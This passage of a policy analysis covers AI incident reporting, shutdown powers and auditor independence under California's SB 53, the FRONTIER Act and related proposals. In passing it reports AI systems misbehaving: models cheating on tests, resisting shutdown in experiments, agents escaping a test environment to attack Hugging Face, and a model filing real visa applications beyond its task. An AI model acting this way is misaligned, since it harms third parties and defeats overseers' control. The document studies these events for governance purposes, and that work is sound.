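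Those signs are too common to justify a shutdown by themselves. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, and a state that stopped a widely used model every time would do a lot of damage. These signs would work better as reasons for officials to demand information immediately. A shutdown could then require a further finding, for instance that the model is still causing or is likely to cause serious harm, and that the company can't or won't contain it.

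Officials would also need to know what a shutdown would break. Bureau of AI advises organisations to document how each important system can be disabled, who can do it, how long it takes and which other systems would fail. It recommends a discussion exercise first, then a live drill where feasible. A state test could check the same four points that organisations are advised to document.

A live drill interrupts a service that people use. A developer could limit the disruption by stopping one region or one group of copies at a time, but that wouldn't prove that it could stop every copy at once. Researchers have found in experiments that some models interfere with attempts to shut them down, so the shutoff should work without the model's cooperation.

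A shutdown order would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because neither OpenAI nor the state knew about it in time. Officials can use a shutdown power effectively only if they learn about the danger in time, so the reporting changes are at least as important.

It is also uncertain how far California's authority extends beyond the state. In 2023 it could stop Cruise's driverless cars only on its own roads. California can address an order to the many leading AI developers headquartered there, but their models run in data centres elsewhere and serve customers around the world. A developer would probably challenge an order to switch off a model for everyone.

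### Who chooses the verifiers

Most of these proposals depend on outside experts who are willing to criticise the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

Under the recommendations, California would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider having state officials assign evaluations, so that developers no longer choose their own examiners. Assigning evaluations is the stronger remedy because it removes the pressure on auditors to please the developers who choose them. A licensing agency can punish an auditor that has clearly been too lenient, but it will struggle to detect one that asks fewer difficult questions.

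The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public cloud-computing project. This would make outside audits more expensive, and some developers would buy less auditing if they could choose the amount. The surcharge therefore makes sense only if the state sets a minimum for audits.

Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged that the report moved the discussion on independent evaluation forward. Cuéllar had earlier helped lead the working group whose report shaped SB 53. With 12 others, he also co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out that law. *Trust but Verify* argues that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere, which is hard to dispute, since New York and Illinois have already copied much of SB 53.

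### From recommendations to a California law

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Members can introduce bills from December 7. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect at the start of 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote, but independent testing still could not begin until the state approved verification organisations. The criteria for approving them aren't due until May 2027. The 48-hour deadline and the new definition of an incident don't depend on those approvals, so lawmakers could pass them first.

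Newsom wants Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and he presented the plan in Washington as a contrast with Trump, so Republicans in Congress may find it harder to support.

### The White House accord and task force

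The federal government has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.

On December 3, the White House announced deadlines for the accord, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). It said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

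These audits could start a year before Illinois requires them. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, so the auditors may at first have little to measure those controls against. The companies also choose the auditors, so the pressure that Saurous described remains.

Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline breaks no federal law. But California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could face a penalty.

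In October, Anthropic disclosed an incident involving unintended visa applications. The White House task force has also demanded immediate disclosure of incidents and is designing a process for it. An unintended visa application is unlikely to kill or injure anyone, so SB 53 would rarely require a company to report one. No general federal law requires such reports either, so for now the task force probably depends on companies' cooperation.

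A requirement to report "immediately" could also still allow weeks of delay, because a company could take that long to decide that an incident has happened. The task force could avoid this by requiring a report once the company reasonably believes that an incident has happened, as in Illinois.

### Incident reports under the FRONTIER Act

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July, the same week OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and divide developers into three groups.

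| Developer | Threshold in the July text | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish transparency reports, report incidents |
| Large frontier | Also $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also publish a safety framework, register, have a yearly independent audit |
| Very large frontier | Also $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending | Also retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment |

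The lower revenue threshold would cover some well-funded start-ups that are exempt from SB 53's strictest duties, which start at $500 million in revenue. About five companies would fall into the top group.

All three groups would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Under the July text, these incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. They also include a model deceiving its developer, with the same exception for tests as in SB 53.

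OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach under this definition, because agents that leave a closed test environment and attack another company have fairly clearly escaped their developer's control. It is less clear whether Anthropic would have had to report its three incidents, because its models reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and arguably did what the test asked, but to the wrong targets. A definition of "loss of control" would help, since companies could otherwise disagree about whether every minor escape from a test needs a federal report.

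The report could be very short. The bill requires it to state the date, why the incident qualifies and whether the incident involved internal use, and leaves further content to later regulations. The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to demand documents or summon witnesses, so the office would have trouble spotting a misleading report.

A company could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). A report filed ten days late could therefore lead to a penalty of up to $10 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and help enforce the law. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risk from their models, including risk from internal use.

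### The federal shutdown power

The July text would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary would first have to find in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a term whose casualty and damage thresholds are much the same as those in SB 53.

A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company would get a quick hearing at which the government would have to prove its case, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

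Covering internal use is valuable because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The attack was alarming, but the Secretary probably could not have suspended the prototype, because it would have been difficult to prove that the attack was about to cause 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as the threshold requires. The government would therefore learn about many more incidents than it could act on.

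FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, sees this restraint as an advantage. The Commerce Department would license specialist verification organisations to do the routine work and step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. To get a licence, an organisation would need technical expertise and independence from the developers it assesses.

The weak point is how warnings reach the Secretary. The verification organisations that assess the very large developers would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Reports from other developers would go to the Under Secretary, who would have no duty to pass them on. A smaller developer's model could be just as dangerous, so it would make sense to extend the 72-hour duty to the Under Secretary's staff.

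### What would happen to state laws

The July version would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier developers. That would displace the central parts of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, as well as California's proposed 48-hour deadline. States could still apply their general laws and regulate how organisations use AI.

A state shutdown power is not obviously on that list. California might therefore keep the authority to stop a model but lose the reports it would use to decide when to do so. A court would have to decide which parts of the state's plan remained in force, particularly the independent testing meant to show whether a shutoff works.

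In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, argued for uniform national standards instead of separate rules in fifty states. Uniform standards would save companies only a modest amount of effort on incident reports, because the three existing state laws are already so similar. The stronger argument is that a federal office could compare incidents from every developer.

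The advocacy group ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the override and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers to report violations. These flaws are worse together because an employee might be outsiders' only source of information about a hidden incident, and the federal office couldn't order the company to hand over its records.

The sponsors seem to have changed their approach in November. Bureau of AI reported that an updated version would set a federal minimum for state AI laws, create an Office of AI Security, guarantee verification organisations embedded access to developers, and cover more incidents, including some that involve deception and critical infrastructure. If "minimum" means that states may set stricter rules, California could keep its shorter deadline.

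The update would also add civil penalties for near misses. Penalizing companies for failing to report a near miss would encourage reporting, but penalizing them for the near miss itself would discourage it and go against the main lesson of aviation reporting.

On November 19, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and allow emergency action against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Jacobs said states could adopt stronger protections.

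Neither bill is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act was pending before two House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of that month and that it was unclear whether senators would introduce a bill before the November election. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

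### Anthropic's draft and the role of the courts

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

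The four proposals differ most in who makes the decision to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | State officials | In an emergency, if the company refuses to act |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce, followed by a hearing | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger |
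| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk |

Requiring a court order protects companies and their customers from an official who acts for political reasons or on weak evidence. It also causes delay, though perhaps less than it first appears, because US judges can issue temporary orders within hours when the danger is urgent. Proof is a bigger problem, because most of the evidence about a dangerous model is on its developer's servers, and a government that receives only a short incident report would have little to show a judge.

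## How much detail to fix in law and how much to leave to developers

A law can require developers to report an incident within 72 hours, or just "promptly". It can list the situations in which a developer must stop a model, or let the developer decide when a risk has become too high. Lawmakers in every field face this choice, and Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the classic economic analysis of it.

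Kaplow, a law professor, distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, for example by setting a 72-hour deadline, while a regulator or court decides what a standard requires afterwards, for example by judging whether nine days was prompt. A "prescriptive standard" is a rule in Kaplow's sense, so "open standard" is a clearer name for a duty to act "promptly".

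### What rules and open standards cost

A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers must study the problem and settle the answer in advance. An open standard takes more work each time someone applies it, because companies pay lawyers to predict how a court will read it, and the court then has to work out the answer. A rule therefore saves work overall when similar situations come up often.

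The figures in this table are invented. They compare a reporting deadline with a test for when a developer must shut a model down.

| Invented figures | Report "within 72 hours" | Report "promptly" | Shut down if listed events occur | Shut down if the risk is "unreasonable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to write | $2 million | $200,000 | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Cost per case | $5,000 | $65,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
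| Cases in two years | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | $2.5 million | $6.7 million | $11 million | $6.5 million |

The 72-hour rule costs $1.8 million more to write than "promptly" but saves $60,000 per case, so it becomes cheaper after 30 cases. The list of shutdown events costs $9.5 million more and saves $500,000 per case, so it breaks even after 19. At five cases a year, that would take almost four years, and lawmakers would probably have to rewrite the list before then.

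This calculation leaves out mistakes. Suppose that over the two years the list raises the chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster by one in a thousand. That is worth $10 million on average, more than the $4.5 million the list adds to the cost. So a rule can be worth writing for a very rare event, but only if it lists the right warning signs.

The number of cases can also change. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, according to Matias and Zhang. If agents start to cause many similar incidents, lawmakers will have a stronger reason to replace an open standard with a rule.

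Another weakness of an open standard is that a developer knows what a precaution would cost and what its model did, while a regulator often doesn't. The developer can use that knowledge to choose better precautions, or to claim that an expensive one was unreasonable.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided, before or after people act, from how complex the law is. A 72-hour deadline is a simple rule, while a long list of factors for a court to weigh is a complex standard. A longer law therefore doesn't necessarily settle more in advance. California's SB 53 names ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover but fixes very little about what the developer must do.

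Complexity also makes a law harder to learn. SB 53 has four kinds of critical safety incident. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) lists all four, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) leaves out deception, the only kind that a developer may have to report before anyone has been harmed.

### The case for starting with principles

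In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to frontier AI. They recommend that lawmakers start mostly with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and add detail as safety practices mature.

One proposal is to set the level of detail separately for each requirement, based on how well experts understand the risk, whether anyone knows what behaviour would reduce it, how much companies need certainty, and how far companies' interests match the public's. The legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary technical standards could then supply the detail, depending on who has the expertise, who can update the text quickly, whose interests fit the purpose of the law, and who can supervise whom.

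The researchers applied these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. The table shows their conclusions for six.

| Practice | Suggested detail | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing information about models, safeguards and incidents | Quite specific | Governments largely know what to ask for, and companies have reasons to withhold it |
| Letting outsiders report ordinary software flaws | Relatively specific | Existing programmes offer tested methods |
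| Protecting model weights | In the middle | Security experts know a lot, but attacks specific to AI are less well understood |
| Safety policies with thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Fairly abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards are enough |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Fairly abstract | The science is young, and developers know their own models best |
| Preventing misuse, including readiness to withdraw a model quickly | Quite abstract | The best techniques will probably change |

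Schuett and colleagues' approach depends on close supervision. They want regulators to have investigative powers and the expertise to correct poor practices, perhaps with some staff based permanently in developers' offices. They also want independent groups to test models and check whether companies follow their safety policies.

They accept that more rules might be better if the assumptions behind this advice fail. They assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, and that frontier developers are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

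Schuett and colleagues use the US nuclear industry as an example of adding detail too early. Regulators began with specific rules for power plants, which were burdensome and did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident. From the 1990s, the regulator moved towards principles. But Schuett and colleagues note that nuclear regulators started out with more expertise than the industry, while AI regulators have less than AI developers.

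### How that advice has held up

Events in 2026 support the view that the risks were changing too fast for precise rules. SB 53 counted loss of control of a model as an incident only if it killed or injured someone. When hundreds of AI agents then attacked Hugging Face without hurting anyone, the law's clear wording left out an event that officials badly needed to know about.

That failure also exposes a problem with the 2024 paper, which argued that disclosure, including disclosure of incidents, was ready for specific rules. Governments knew roughly what a report should contain but found it much harder to decide which events should be reported.

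The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports their caution about testing. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so a statutory test for it would probably have been arbitrary.

But California is a poor test of the full proposal because lawmakers adopted only part of it. SB 53 leaves the content of safety frameworks to developers, as Schuett and colleagues advised, but it imposes no general duty on them to keep risks acceptably low. It also gives Cal OES no power to demand logs.

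The EU's rules for general-purpose models are closer to the proposal, since they combine a broad duty to reduce systemic risks with a regulator that can investigate. But the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell how well it will use them.

Future laws need to take the most care with the assumption that developers can afford lawyers to interpret broad principles. This is true of the handful of firms that train the largest models, but California's November recommendations would set baseline standards for all AI developers, including small firms that can't afford that help. The small firms would need short, specific rules.

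### Ways to combine firmness and flexibility

Lawmakers rarely choose a pure rule or a pure open standard. The table compares seven devices that combine the two.

| Device | Example | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers write their own framework and must follow it | California, New York, Illinois | Each company can fit the plan to its own systems | A company can promise little or weaken its promises later |
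| A code offers a recognised way to comply | EU | Experts can supply detail without changing the law | Companies that don't sign have vaguer duties |
| An agency may add detail | New York | It can act faster than a legislature | It needs expert staff and cannot go beyond the statute |
| An agency reviews definitions every year | California | The law gets a regular check against new technology | Lawmakers can ignore the advice |
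| A state accepts equivalent federal rules | California, New York | Companies avoid duplicate work | The state has less control over what it receives |
| First reports may be incomplete | EU, California, New York | Officials hear early without forcing companies to guess | Gaps may remain if the law requires no second report |
| Outside auditors check compliance | Illinois, from 2028 | Someone other than the company tests its promises | Auditing methods are immature, and companies choose the auditor |

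Some of these devices work well only in pairs. A company's own framework needs an outside check, because otherwise the company is the main judge of whether it kept its promises. A law that accepts an incomplete first report also needs to require the company to complete it later. California lets companies write their own frameworks and file incomplete first reports, but it doesn't require outside checks or completed reports.

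The advocacy group ARI pointed out early, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that SB 53 binds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic outside check on whether they comply. ARI expected that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This was a good prediction, since a watchdog group made both of the main public accusations against OpenAI under the law.

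Audits would help, but they move some of the uncertainty from the developer to the auditor. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, while lawmakers are still learning about evaluators' work and its pitfalls. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a promised test, but judging whether the test was any good is much harder.

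A code's strength depends on its legal effect. Companies that follow certain official EU technical standards are presumed to comply with the law, but those that follow the AI code are not. The lack of this presumption makes the code less attractive to sign, but it also protects the public if the code contains a mistake.

Technical standards can also be slow to write because many participants have to agree on them. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the standards that companies needed were late. An agency that can issue its own rules may be quicker if it has enough staff.

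California's yearly review covers too little. It applies to definitions such as "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but not to the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused most of the problems in 2026.

Accepting federal equivalents could become more important if the federal government writes reporting rules. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the White House task force has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. A short definition of "equivalent" in California's law would help, because a federal process might be faster than the state's but cover fewer events.

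### Carnegie's advice to California

In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study, Singer and colleagues identify how detailed frameworks should be as one of California's most important early decisions. They also single out which companies the policies should cover and how officials should decide which incident information needs attention first. They expect all three choices to shape how California manages AI risks for years.

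Governments regulating AI face what has been called an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices and making them disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

This reasoning suggests that frameworks need a minimum level of detail. Lawmakers can learn almost nothing from a promise to "test models appropriately". A framework that names the tests, the results that would trigger extra safeguards and the person who decides could teach them much more, even if every company chose different tests.

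Cal OES could triage reports better by asking whether anyone is still in danger and whether the event shows something officials didn't know. Reports of continuing danger need an answer within hours, while those that show something new need an expert more than a quick reply. If Cal OES ranked reports by the harm done instead, a near miss that revealed a new kind of failure might wait behind a familiar accident.

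Cal OES can probably set up such a system without a new law, because SB 53 requires it to review developers' reports but doesn't set the order of review. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, now works at Cal OES. Setting a minimum standard for frameworks would probably require a new law, because no California agency has clear authority to do it.

The study describes "trust but verify" as giving government bodies the power to check companies' claims. That is the aim, but ARI's criticism is a fairer description of SB 53 as it stands. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

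### The arguments for more and less detail

Even careful readers disagree about what vague duties require. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, SB 53 frameworks must "include independent assessments". But the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company that uses no outside assessors could comply under the committee's reading but not under Brookings'.

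Several critics want the laws to be more detailed about what happens after an incident. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require a report but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a company must keep. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. Matias and Zhang want New York to write standards for reports, and GovAI wants governments to specify which data companies must preserve.

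Reports also need common definitions to be comparable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that US states and other countries broadly agree on how to regulate frontier AI but differ on key definitions and scope. CSIS warns that such differences may seem small but have often held up legislation. Differing definitions also make statistics unreliable, because two governments could count the same breach differently.

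Schuett and colleagues, by contrast, worry that detailed rules will soon be out of date and that companies will comply only for show. They give the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that reduced emissions during official tests. An AI company could similarly prepare its shutdown system only for the few copies it expects an inspector to check.

Industry groups have focused more on the burden. The California Chamber of Commerce called SB 53's 15-day deadline inflexible, and the Frontier Model Forum warned against short deadlines for full findings. Both concerns support keeping the first report short rather than making the deadline vague.

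Much of this disagreement goes away when each clause is considered separately. The best arguments against detail concern safety methods, which change quickly. Supporters mostly want detail about records, definitions and evidence, which change more slowly. A law could easily set strict rules for keeping logs while giving developers flexibility in how they make a model safe.

### Deadlines

The law should set the number of hours developers have to report an incident. The question comes up in every incident, any company can measure a deadline in hours, and staff need a clear answer during an emergency. Nobody has shown that 72 hours works better than a week, but most of the benefit comes from having a known limit, so lawmakers don't need to find the perfect number.

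Lawmakers who set a reporting deadline need an easy way to correct it. The US road-safety regulator relaxed its crash-reporting deadlines twice by amending its own order, but California would have to pass a new law to shorten its 15-day deadline to 48 hours. A statute could instead set a maximum and let an agency choose a shorter deadline.

The event that starts the reporting period is harder to specify. A rule that starts the period at "reasonable belief" still contains an open standard, because someone must decide afterwards when the company knew enough. Starting it at the first automated alert would remove the doubt but could produce many false alarms. An agency could instead specify whose knowledge counts, such as anyone responsible for security or for testing models. Companies would then have a strong reason to make sure warnings from those teams reached the people who file reports.

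### The definition of an incident

The definition needs both a fixed list and room to change. Hoefer describes an Anthropic incident that shows why. The company asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised.

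Different definitions would cover different events:

| Event | Covered if the law requires an injury | Covered if it requires unauthorised access | Covered if it requires an unintended action by a model outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | No | Yes | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not, since the form was public | Yes |
| Theft of model weights that nobody has used yet | No | Yes | No |

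Under SB 53, a loss of control or a theft of weights counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has called its failure to cover the OpenAI breach a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Unauthorised access would be a better basis for an urgent report, because it is serious and fairly easy to recognise. A rule about every unintended action would cover the visa applications, but also an agent that emailed the wrong customer. Companies could report such events in a regular summary.

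The fixed list of reportable incidents should depend on facts that an outsider could check. Words like "demonstrably" and "materially increased" let the developer, which knows the most about an incident, decide whether to report it. But no list will cover every new kind of failure, so an agency needs the power to add categories and to drop those that produce mostly trivial reports.

A general clause for "other events that reveal a serious loss of control" could cover new failures until lawmakers update the law. Punishing a company heavily for an honest mistake about such a vague phrase would be unfair, so lawmakers could limit penalties under that clause to companies that recognised the danger and hid it.

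### Reports and evidence

Report forms should be fairly detailed, since officials need to compare incidents across companies. The four items that California and New York require are enough for a first notice. A later report should also name the model and describe what it had access to, the sequence of events, the harm, the safeguards that failed and the repairs. An agency can write this form better than a legislature, because it will learn which questions companies misunderstand.

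Laws should set firmer rules for preserving evidence than for analyzing it, because a company may take weeks to find the cause of an incident but can stop deleting logs immediately. At OpenAI, repairs in early July cleared the agents' first message board before anyone understood what it was for. A duty to copy the affected records before changing the system would have required little work compared with trying to reconstruct them later.

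The exact records should vary by system, because an agent that browses the web leaves different traces from a model that answers questions. A law could require enough information to reconstruct what the model did and leave the technical format to an agency. The law would also have to limit storage and access, since the records may contain users' private conversations.

### Response plans

Developers should write most of their own response plans. A company with one chatbot needs a different plan from one whose agents run inside thousands of businesses. If the law prescribed every step, staff might follow the list and miss the problem.

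But every company's plan should identify who is in charge at any hour, how employees raise a warning, who can restrict a model, and when the company will tell users and other affected organisations. It should also be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company followed it.

Exercises are a good way to test whether a response plan works in practice. An auditor could give a testing team an invented warning and see whether it reaches the person in charge within a day. OpenAI, where the late-May warning never reached the right leaders, might have failed that test. A law requiring companies to have a response team would not necessarily have gotten the warning to those leaders.

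### Shutdown

Laws should treat the ability to stop a model differently from the decision to stop it. Schuett and colleagues wanted to keep requirements for rapid withdrawal abstract because techniques for preventing misuse will change. That is a good reason not to prescribe the technology, but a law can still require a result. They suggest a similar approach to misuse, in which technical standards set a goal, such as a level of resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards, and developers choose how to reach it.

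A shutdown rule could require a developer to keep a list of all the copies it controls, state how long it needs to stop them, and prove it in a drill. A single time limit for everyone would probably be a mistake, because a chatbot can stop mid-sentence, while an agent moving hospital records may need to finish or undo a step first. An agency could set limits for different uses after seeing the results of some drills.

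Fixed rules are much less suited to deciding how to respond in an emergency, because emergencies are rare and vary widely. In the Cruise crash, a safety response chosen in advance made the accident worse. A rule that switched off every copy of a model after a listed event could cause similar harm if hospitals or power companies depended on the model.

If the law leaves the decision to stop a model entirely to the developer, the developer may delay because stopping a popular model loses it money. A law could require the developer to list warning signs in advance and, when one appears, either restrict the model or record its reasons for not doing so and send them to the regulator within hours. The developer could still use its judgement, but would have to justify its decision while others still had time to intervene.
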